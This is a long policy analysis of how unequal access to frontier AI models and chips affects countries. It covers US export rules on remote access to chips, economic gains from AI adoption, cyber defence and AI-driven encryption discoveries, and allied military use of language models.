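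The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres "wherever located" if they serve companies from states under arms embargo, and sets a 90-day deadline for data centres that already have such customers. Of the early accounts, Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports both points correctly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly places the restricted data centres inside the embargoed states and wrongly applies the deadline to pending chip sales. The press release covers only remote access and leaves out the five countries, which Johnson includes.

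**Data centres with Chinese customers.** A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed state, or to their subsidiaries. China is by far the most important of these states. BIS will judge applications case by case. "Large" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres networked to work as a unit.

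Under the cautious assumption above, 760 chips could run a chatbot for about two million light users. They could also train a fairly good model in about five months if they were similar to the chips DeepSeek used for V3, which it reported took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. That is too slow for a company at the frontier, which would want many thousands of chips. The threshold therefore seems well placed if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training leading models abroad while leaving small customers alone. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social media app shows next, are exempt at any size.

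One eight-chip server is about 1% of the threshold. Under this rule, a foreign data centre could therefore rent one to a health ministry in an embargoed state without a licence, if the centre had few similar customers. Financial sanctions might still prevent the payment.

The legal method is quite different from the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June. The new rule narrows BIS's older opinions on remote use without entirely overturning them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It puts a condition on the chips, which are physical goods that are shipped, instead of calling the rental an export, and so largely avoids the argument over whether a remote user has received anything. This approach also meant that Commerce didn't have to wait for the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would let it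 regulate remote use directly.

This method works less well for chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips legally in 2024 and takes on a Chinese customer in 2027, no chips cross a border. The rule still treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests the government is relying more on the data centres' need for the next generation of chips than on a clear power over the old ones. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past deployments contestable, and a court might well agree.

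**Licences for five countries.** Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Stan notes that companies using this exemption must file monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules.

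The concern about diversion is supported by some evidence, at least in Singapore, where US officials are investigating Megaspeed, a company with reported deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. But a rule against smuggling could have targeted suspicious buyers instead of covering every university in Brazil. The exemption for American companies is also based on the assumption that the location of a company's headquarters is a good guide to its honesty. A fair argument for the exemption is that American companies that lie are probably easier to punish, but it also gives American cloud providers a large commercial advantage.

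The five countries were not chosen by political alignment. Thailand has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1954, yet it needs a licence for chips that non-aligned India can import without one. Companies from allied countries get no special treatment either. Amazon doesn't need a licence if it wants to build in Jakarta, but a Japanese cloud company does, as an Indonesian one would.

The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which had gone unenforced for a year and a half, and removes the entry for model weights from the control list. After the June order, some lawyers had hoped that Commerce would define which models it controls, but the repeal removes the only definition the government had.

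### Renting, buying American or buying Chinese

Renting is the quickest way to get chips, and it needs no new building. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting 376 H200s costs just under $10 million a year, compared with about $14 million to buy them. A government that expects to keep them in use for two years or more would probably save money by buying, even after paying for electricity and staff. A government unsure of demand should rent first.

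Either way, running an open model can be far cheaper than paying for the best closed one. If a million people used Fable 5.2 for the same 20 billion tokens a day, with DeepSeek's mix of input and output tokens, the bill at list prices would be about $109 million a year. Large customers negotiate discounts, but the saving could still be large on work that an open model does equally well.

Renting chips leaves a state dependent on the cloud company and its government, and the November rule encourages some states to rent. If Indonesia's health ministry wants to run Kimi on its own H200s, someone must get a licence for the chips. If it rents them from an American company's data centre in Jakarta, the company can bring them in without one. The model and its speed are the same either way, but a supplier could not switch off chips that the ministry had bought. This is a perverse incentive for a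 country trying to become less dependent, though it presumably benefits American cloud companies.

A state that has bought American chips can keep running them without further US permission, provided it observes the licence conditions, and a well-maintained server should last about five years. The state depends on the United States again when it wants to expand or replace its chips. Denmark can buy freely for now, the United Arab Emirates can buy large quantities under conditions it negotiated, and Malaysia needs permission for each purchase. If Malaysian engineers design their own chip, they also have fewer ways under the November rule to show a foreign factory that the chip is not a controlled one.

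Chinese chips would free a state from most of this, but they are hard to get and have their own risks. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could hold the trillion-parameter model but would have almost no room left for conversations, and in practice a ministry would need more. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers who can adapt it are scarce outside China. Chinese factories have also struggled to make enough chips for Chinese customers.

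American law also restricts these buyers. In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei had probably made its Ascend chips with American technology, so using them anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls. Later that month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips for a national AI service. That many chips might be enough to run a chatbot for several million people. Her office withdrew the announcement the next day. It is unclear whether American pressure caused the withdrawal, but a government that also wants Nvidia chips has a reason not to provoke BIS, which licenses their export.

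That makes Chinese chips most attractive to states that cannot buy American ones anyway. A country such as Malaysia has more to lose, and will probably keep a small number of chips for its essential services, rent the rest from American companies, and watch how quickly Huawei improves.

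## Effects on national economies

So far, the economic differences linked to AI follow a country's wealth far more closely than whether it is allied with the United States. People who expect unequal access to split the world economy usually argue that better access leads to more use, which raises productivity and so widens the gaps between states. There is good evidence that AI speeds up particular tasks, but much less that better access makes a country use AI more. No study seems to have measured a difference in national income caused by having a better model.

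### Which countries use AI most

The broadest figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company starts with anonymous data from its own software and adjusts them for the devices people use in each of 147 economies. The table gives some results from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

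| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |

Americans get frontier models first and with the fewest restrictions, yet the United States ranked only 21st. So something other than access must explain most of the differences among rich countries.

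Better models seem to attract users when they remove an obstacle such as poor performance in the local language. The share of people using AI in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. Use in Japan also grew as models improved in Japanese, although Microsoft partly attributes this to national policy. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, people in Malawi and Laos, whose main languages are scarce in training data, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access.

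Across the whole range of countries, Anthropic found that 1% higher GDP per person was associated with about 0.7% higher use of Claude per working-age person. If that relationship held throughout, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per working-age person. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed Anthropic's data and found that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Other causes, possibly including politics, may explain those differences.

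In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The figure for the Global South was 16.2%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in a year, but use grew at almost the same rate in both regions, with the North's share rising only from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. Internet access accounts for a lot of the difference. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South, and among people who are online, the share using AI in the North is roughly 1.3 times that in the South.

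These figures are rough. Microsoft gives twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, the same share in every period, so it presumably estimated them as a group. Microsoft also counts a person who asked one question in three months the same as someone who uses AI all day.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares more than 70 countries and finds that the leading ones use three times as much of the company's models' "thinking" per person as the lagging ones. Vietnam and Pakistan are among the top users of agents. India is in the top five for reasoning per ChatGPT Plus subscriber, according to *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap*, though these paying subscribers are probably richer and more technical than most Indians. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* reasonably objects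 that OpenAI treats more reasoning as more productivity and would itself profit from heavier use.

### From faster work to more output

Some of the best evidence that AI raises productivity comes from randomised trials. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the results of three, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which randomly chosen software developers got an assistant that suggests code. Developers using it completed 26% more tasks. The true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%, but the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gain to anything except the assistant.

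Who benefits is less clear. Less experienced developers gained the most in those trials. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which beginners used AI most while experienced programmers got the productivity gains. The study observed people who had chosen their own tools, so it provides weaker evidence about causes than the trials do. The disagreement matters for poorer countries, which tend to have fewer experienced programmers, because AI could help them catch up if beginners gain most.

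Even a large gain in one task may do little for final output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools, comparing those who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by the changes developers saved, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once interactive agents were added and by 180% with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

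The researchers explain that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. If output depends equally on coding and human review, with that elasticity, and the amount of review stays fixed, a 40% increase in coding raises output by 14%, a 140% increase by 23%, and a 180% increase by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%.

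In this example, a company in Jakarta that has interactive agents but not autonomous ones gives up about one point of output. The frontier premium is small because human review limits everyone's output. It could become much larger if the best models, but not the weaker ones, could also do the reviewing and testing.

### Calculating the national gain

Economists commonly estimate how much AI adds to a country's productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it affects, the share of those tasks for which people adopt it, and the cost saving per task.

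| Case | Tasks affected | Adoption | Saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Weaker model | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Weaker model, half the adoption | 20% | 25% | 20% | 1% |
| Best model, half the adoption | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.5% |

A country that goes from the first case to the third loses two points. If its model gets weaker first, that accounts for one point and lower adoption for the other. If adoption falls first, the country loses 1.5 points from that and only 0.5 from the weaker model. Averaged over the two orders, lower adoption accounts for 1.25 points and the weaker model for 0.75. A country whose people barely use AI therefore gains little from better access alone.

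The assumed drop in savings from 30% to 20% is probably too large for routine work such as translation, where open models do nearly as well as frontier models.

Published estimates of the productivity gains from AI vary widely. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares two for the United States. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that using it is cost-effective for 23% of those, and that it saves 27% of labour costs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 60%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying each set of figures gives 1.2% and 12%, but labour is only a little over half of all costs, so the productivity gains come to about 0.7% and 6.8% over ten years. This tenfold disagreement makes it difficult to estimate precisely how much of the gain a country would lose by having a second-best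 model.

### What the international models assume

Cerutti and colleagues go on to estimate the effects by region. They take the productivity gain in a benchmark country and adjust it for each region's exposure, preparedness and access:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (regional exposure × preparedness ÷ benchmark exposure × preparedness) × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 on it, and low-income countries score 0.35. Access covers chips, data and infrastructure, and a value of 1 means unrestricted access.

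In the main scenario, every region has the same access value of 1. If AI raises productivity quickly, US output after ten years is 5.4% higher than it would otherwise have been, compared with 4.4% in the EU and Switzerland, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. The US therefore gains twice as much as low-income countries even with equal access. If access is halved for low-income countries and for every emerging economy except China, the US gain is more than three times that of low-income countries.

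This paper comes closest to separating access from income, electricity and skills, but the halving is an assumption that nobody has measured. The paper also defines access as much more than permission to use the best models. It divides countries by income, so its restricted group includes the Philippines and Thailand, which are American treaty allies. China, the main target of American chip controls, keeps full access in the scenario because it has its own chips and models. The scenario gives a sense of how much access could matter, but it cannot show whether access follows alignment.

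The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more optimistic about growth than the IMF researchers, whose faster scenario raises world output by nearly 4% over a decade, or about 0.4% a year. UNDP's *Why AI may widen inequality between countries* (2025), which focuses on Asia and the Pacific, suggests that AI could add 2% or more to annual GDP growth. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* notes that nearly 70% of AI users live in developing countries, but that use is close to 5% in many low-income countries. It warns that unequal readiness could widen the gaps between countries.

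UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, and the World Bank also focus on general readiness. UNCTAD ranks countries' readiness for new technologies by their digital infrastructure, skills, research, industry and finance. The World Bank organised its 2025 report on AI around connectivity, computing power, data and skills. Neither the ranking nor the report estimates what a country loses by having the second-best model instead of the best.

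### Paying foreign suppliers

A country that rents its AI from abroad pays part of the gain to the supplier. At Fable 5.2's list prices, 20,000 tokens a day, mostly input, cost about $109 a year per user. For a $1 trillion economy with 50 million such users, the total is about $5.5 billion a year. If AI raises output by 3%, or $30 billion, the country keeps more than four-fifths of the gain.

Running agents that use a hundred times as many tokens would cost about $10,900 per person a year at the same prices. That is roughly an eighth of GDP per person in Norway, but more than twice GDP per person in Indonesia. Most Indonesian companies would have to reserve agents for their most valuable work or run a cheaper open model, which would still mean paying for imported chips. The Philippines mostly could not afford the bill even though it is a treaty ally, while the United Arab Emirates could afford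 it without being one.

The IMF paper probably misses some of these payments. Its model includes trade in AI-intensive services but no foreign-owned companies, so it leaves out the profits that an American supplier's local subsidiary sends home.

### Losing the service suddenly

HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and plan for losing a model they depend on. There seems to be no public estimate of what the June shutdown cost firms abroad.

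Suppose a company in Milan has 1,000 employees who cost $300 a day each, and AI saves them 5% of their time. Losing access to the AI would cost the company $15,000 a day, or $180,000 over the twelve working days of the June shutdown. If an older model preserves four-fifths of the benefit, as Claude Opus 4.8 might have done in June, the loss falls to $36,000. The company also has to pay engineers to switch and retest its systems. A firm that sells software built on the model, like Legion, has more to lose because its customers may leave.

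The June shutdown of Fable 5 is a poor guide to the effects of future interruptions. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built much on it. A shutdown after a year on the market would do considerably more damage.

If AI raises a country's output by 3%, an eighteen-day shutdown that removed the whole gain would cost about 0.15% of annual output. If older models kept working and the gain fell only to 2%, the cost would be about 0.05%. Fear of another shutdown could cost more. If it led companies to use AI for 40% of suitable tasks instead of 50%, the national gain would fall from 3% to 2.4%, a loss of 0.6% of output every year.

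### Whether latecomers can catch up

Adopting AI later has some advantages. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A company that started then paid far less than early users had for the same quality, and it could copy their methods.

AI use has also grown quickly in countries that started late. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 48% in Japan and 47% in Thailand, compared with 25% in the United States. Both countries began from a lower base, which makes fast growth easier, and both already had good phone and internet networks. In Cambodia, the share grew by about 24% up to the first quarter of 2026, but only from 4.6% to 5.7%.

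The main argument against waiting is that people get better at using AI with practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the share of population-adjusted Claude use in the 20 countries with the highest use per person rose from 45% to 48% between two of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's researchers warned that early advantages could reinforce themselves. This is plausible, but a three-point shift between two reports is weak evidence, and Claude's users are not typical of AI users in general. Prices fall for everyone, but each company has to build up its own experience, so a short delay probably does little harm compared with a delay of many years.

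### Wealth or alignment

The fairest test is to compare countries of roughly similar income. These are Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026.

| US treaty ally | Share using AI | Country without a US defence treaty | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 31.1% | Austria | 34.1% |
| Turkey | 17.4% | Kazakhstan | 15.9% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | South Africa | 23.1% |
| Philippines | 20.1% | Vietnam | 26.5% |

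The ally has the lower share in three of the four pairs. Four pairs are too few to prove much, and the result depends on which countries are compared. If Indonesia, at 14.1%, replaces Vietnam, the Philippines has the higher share. Still, if alliance with the United States gave a country a large advantage in everyday AI use, it ought to be visible in these comparisons.

Politics is more likely to affect AI use in countries that American companies refuse to serve. Microsoft estimates that only 9.5% of working-age Russians use AI, well below the share in Kazakhstan, which has a similar income. But Microsoft's estimates probably miss many people who use Russian or Chinese products. Its figure for China is 16.4%, whereas China's official internet survey counted 515 million generative AI users in mid-2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft's estimate for Iran, which is under heavy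 American sanctions, is slightly higher than its estimate for Thailand.

Gaps in AI use between countries follow mainly wealth, and language and government policy probably explain much of the rest. It is harder to tell whether political alignment affects how much each user gains, because allies and non-aligned states have mostly been able to buy the same general-purpose models at the same time. A long cut-off from frontier models that spared only allies would test this. The economic harm would depend heavily on whether the best AI agents had by then taken over the reviewing and testing that now limit everyone's gains from AI.

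## Effects on cyber defence and military power

Unequal access to frontier models is likely to do more harm in cyber defence than in ordinary business. Getting a better translation model two months late makes little difference to a bank, but the same delay in getting a model that finds security flaws may decide whether the bank fixes a flaw before criminals discover it. Those without access still get much of the benefit through software updates. Codebreaking has divided governments more sharply. When American laboratories found weaknesses in widely used encryption, the US government briefed Britain through classified channels, while EU governments worried that they were not being told everything.

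### Why a few months can matter

The value of early access depends on the order of events. A security team uses a new model to find a flaw, then writes a repair, tests it and installs it. Some months later, criminals and hostile intelligence services get a comparable model and can find the same flaw. If the repair is already in place, they gain nothing from it. Otherwise the organisation is exposed until it catches up:

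months exposed = wait for the model + time to repair − months until attackers have a comparable model

A result of zero or less means the organisation finished in time. The table assumes attackers get a comparable model six months after the first users do, which is about how far open-weight models have recently trailed in cyber work.

| Time to repair | Access on day one | Access after two months | Access after six months, with everyone else |
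|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Not exposed | Not exposed | 1 month |
| 4 months | Not exposed | Not exposed | 4 months |
| 6 months | Not exposed | 2 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |

Foreign security teams waited at most about two months for Mythos 5.1. A wait of that length does no harm to an organisation that can finish its repairs in four months, as most software companies probably can. A hospital that cannot switch off its scanners, or a water company whose pumps run on twenty-year-old controllers, may need much longer, and each extra month of waiting can leave it exposed for another month.

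Six months may also be too optimistic, because an intelligence service could steal access to a restricted model or use one that its own country's laboratories have not released. The sequence restarts with each new model. With new Mythos models arriving every two or three months, a slow organisation could still be repairing the first batch of flaws when the third arrived.

### Shared software and local systems

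If a Project Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Linux or a web browser, the developers publish a fix that a bank in Lagos can install as soon as a bank in New York can, and neither bank needs access to Mythos. Anthropic prefers partners whose code millions of people use, so its choice of partners also helps many states that have none in the programme.

But a published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. AI makes that comparison faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, urged organisations to prepare for a wave of repairs to problems that had built up over decades. An outsider that installs updates within days may well be safer than it was before Mythos existed. One that takes a year is probably in more danger, because attackers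 now know about previously unnoticed flaws.

A state without the best models is at the clearest disadvantage in protecting software that only it uses, because nobody publishes repairs for that software. If a contractor in Accra wrote a land registry system in 2009, no Glasswing partner would have any reason to look at it, and probably none would have the code. The registry's own staff would have to check it with whatever model they could get. The public version of Fable will review code for them, and GLM-5.3 would find many of the simpler flaws. A foreign intelligence service with a stronger model might still find flaws they had missed, though it would have to steal the code first or probe the system from outside.

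### What Mythos found, and who could act on it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Organisations with access, from JPMorganChase to water suppliers abroad, began to search their own systems. Arab News reported in June that security experts feared attackers with such a model would greatly speed up attacks on banks. American officials shared the concern, and in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large American banks to discuss Mythos.

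Governments without access had fewer options. The EU asked for access so that it could study how the model affected its own security. Any government could tell its hospitals and utilities to install updates faster, which is useful advice but does not protect locally written software.

It is hard to tell how much safer the early users became, because banks and utilities rarely publish what they find in their own systems. Comparing the number of break-ins at organisations with and without Mythos would also prove little, because the first partners were large companies with excellent security teams and would probably have had fewer break-ins anyway.

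### The argument for restricting access

Attackers can use Mythos too, which is the main reason for withholding it. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes how they could exploit the same flaws to freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals or cut off telephone and internet services. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The simulated network had no security staff defending it, so a well-defended real one would be harder to attack.

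Every additional user also gives attackers another possible route to the model. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in a thousand chance per month of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of this happening at least once in a month is 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. Anthropic can close a stolen account, but an attacker may need access for only a weekend.

Restrictions can help the people they exclude. A Kenyan bank without Mythos is better off if criminals don't have it either, because the bank then has more time to install patches that others have developed.

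All this is a good reason to vet users but a weaker one to sort them by country, because a French grid operator is hardly more likely to lose its password than an American one. President Macron argued in June that Europe needed Mythos to defend its energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. On this view, keeping the model from allies is a security risk. A grid operator in a non-aligned country such as Brazil could make the same argument.

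### The encryption discoveries of December 2026

Most encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. To break RSA, a widely used method, an attacker has to find the two primes that were multiplied to make a huge number. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different problem of the same kind. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST, the American standards institute, has published "post-quantum" replacements based on other mathematics.

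In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that their models were advancing much faster than expected in the mathematics of codebreaking. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Axios reporting, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to pause. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic has held back such work since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. OpenAI also paused.

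The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*) and did not name the affected methods. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years early.

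*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. People had good reason to be confused, because on 30 November Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues about what the laboratories found. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an American internet company, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet. That may not mean P-256 can be attacked in practice. The best published attack on it with ordinary computers takes about 2^128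 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the attack would still be far too slow to use. A result like this would explain why officials sounded both urgent and calm.

Weak encryption is much harder to fix than a flaw in a browser. Replacing it takes years, and the replacement does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA advisory warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that an organisation is in trouble if the time its data must stay secret, plus the time it needs to switch encryption, is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption. If embassy cables must stay secret for ten years and the switch takes four, the old encryption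 has to remain unbroken for fourteen years.

### Whether to stop the research

The NSA is considering going beyond a pause. It has shown the companies proposed rules that would require people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry to hold American security clearances, and would give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. It is unclear whether these rules would be binding. One of Geo News's sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the government is right to decide who sees what.

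In an article for Fortune, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but objected to slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly in their statement, which is odd because both had reportedly stopped this research. It suggests that at least one of them disliked the pause more than it wanted to say in public.

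Goldwasser's objection is strong against a long pause. Estimates of China's lag range from about 90 days, a figure one Reuters source mentioned, to the six or seven months Epoch AI measured in cyber work. Britain's deadline for switching its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. A pause would have to last years to cover that, and Chinese laboratories could do the same mathematics in the meantime. The NSA's best reply is probably that the attack may need enormous computing power, which China has less of. Officials also fear that Chinese spies could steal the American work, and each new result would give them more to steal.

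But the companies can keep searching without revealing how they do it. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing how they made them, and Goldwasser's argument gives them little reason to do otherwise. If they stopped searching, defenders would not learn which other methods are weak.

### What other governments were told

Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, so the British apparently knew enough to judge it. He would not say which methods it affected and, when asked who had made it, referred the question to the NSA. He expected that only states, not criminals, would be able to use it.

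Australian officials also urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Germany's federal cybersecurity office did the same on 3 December (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). Neither recommendation shows that Washington had briefed either government privately, since the NSA's notice from the day before was public.

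The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (2026), citing Politico, reported that EU officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) adds that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to tell them whether their own systems are secure. Cloudflare, an American company, had received a briefing and may therefore have known more than the governments of some founding NATO members.

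There is no public sign that India, Brazil or Indonesia got more than the published notices. Britain and Australia belong to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States, Canada and New Zealand. On this evidence, the division is between America's closest intelligence partners and other states, including many treaty allies as well as non-aligned countries. The evidence is thin, though, because a government that received a secret briefing would probably not announce it.

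The Europeans' unease is reasonable because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. In 2013 journalists reported that it had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, although Germany was an ally. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

The remedy, post-quantum encryption, is public, so a ministry in Jakarta can install the same encryption as the Pentagon. People everywhere will get much of it through automatic updates, and about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection. But the ministry does not know which weakness is most urgent, so it may spend its first year replacing the wrong systems.

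### What allied forces can use

Armed forces mostly use language models for classified office work. Intelligence analysts use them to translate intercepted messages and look for links between thousands of reports. Planners use them to draft several versions of an operation and check whether the fuel and ammunition would last. They can't use an ordinary Claude account for this because the material has to stay on classified networks. The supplier has to install the model on those networks, with the government's approval.

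Allied forces have made different arrangements for using AI models. In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational command. The system combines battlefield data and lets staff use language models on it. In September 2025 Meta opened its Llama models to several allied governments, including those of France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, for national security work. France's armed forces ministry also has a framework agreement with Mistral and runs the company's models on infrastructure under French control. The US government cannot switch off downloaded Llama models or Mistral models installed in France, but these models are less capable than the best closed ones.

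Replacing American suppliers altogether would be difficult. When the EU considered relying less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sensitive applications, the European defence sector warned of the risks, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). European forces fly American aircraft and exchange data with American headquarters, so dropping American suppliers entirely could make them worse at fighting alongside the United States.

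Allies can share a model's results without sharing the model. An American headquarters can send a Dutch one the model's summary of enemy movements or its proposed list of targets. The Dutch officers cannot query the model, but they remain legally responsible for what they strike. If the Americans revise the plan every hour and the Dutch need six hours to check it, either the Americans must wait or the Dutch must approve plans they have not properly checked. The Americans could also stop sending results. They paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks.

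### When a supplier and a customer disagree

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 because of the company's limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within days, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon still had a model to use. A federal judge later concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center.

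The dispute could have affected foreigners who had no part in it. A supply-chain label can bar contractors from using a product in their work for the Pentagon. A British company that makes parts for American jets might have had to stop using Claude on that work, even if the British government was happy with Anthropic.

Suppliers have also refused service to foreign armed forces. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. A defence ministry can prepare for such a refusal by keeping a second American supplier, but that would not help if the US government barred foreigners from the models, as it did in June.

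### Whether a lead would shift the balance of power

Some strategists expect much larger effects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of vastly superior AI could dominate the others. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. A lead could bring this dominance only if it lasted or grew, rivals failed to copy or steal the technology, and the leader turned it into usable weapons before they caught up.

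A model can help to design a missile defence system, but people still have to build factories, test the equipment and train crews. If American models are seven months ahead of China's and both countries need three years to build the system, the United States will have it seven months before China. If American models also speed up the engineering, so that the United States needs only two years, its lead grows to nineteen months. But if China's larger manufacturing base lets it build the system eight months faster than the United States can, China will have it first despite its weaker models.

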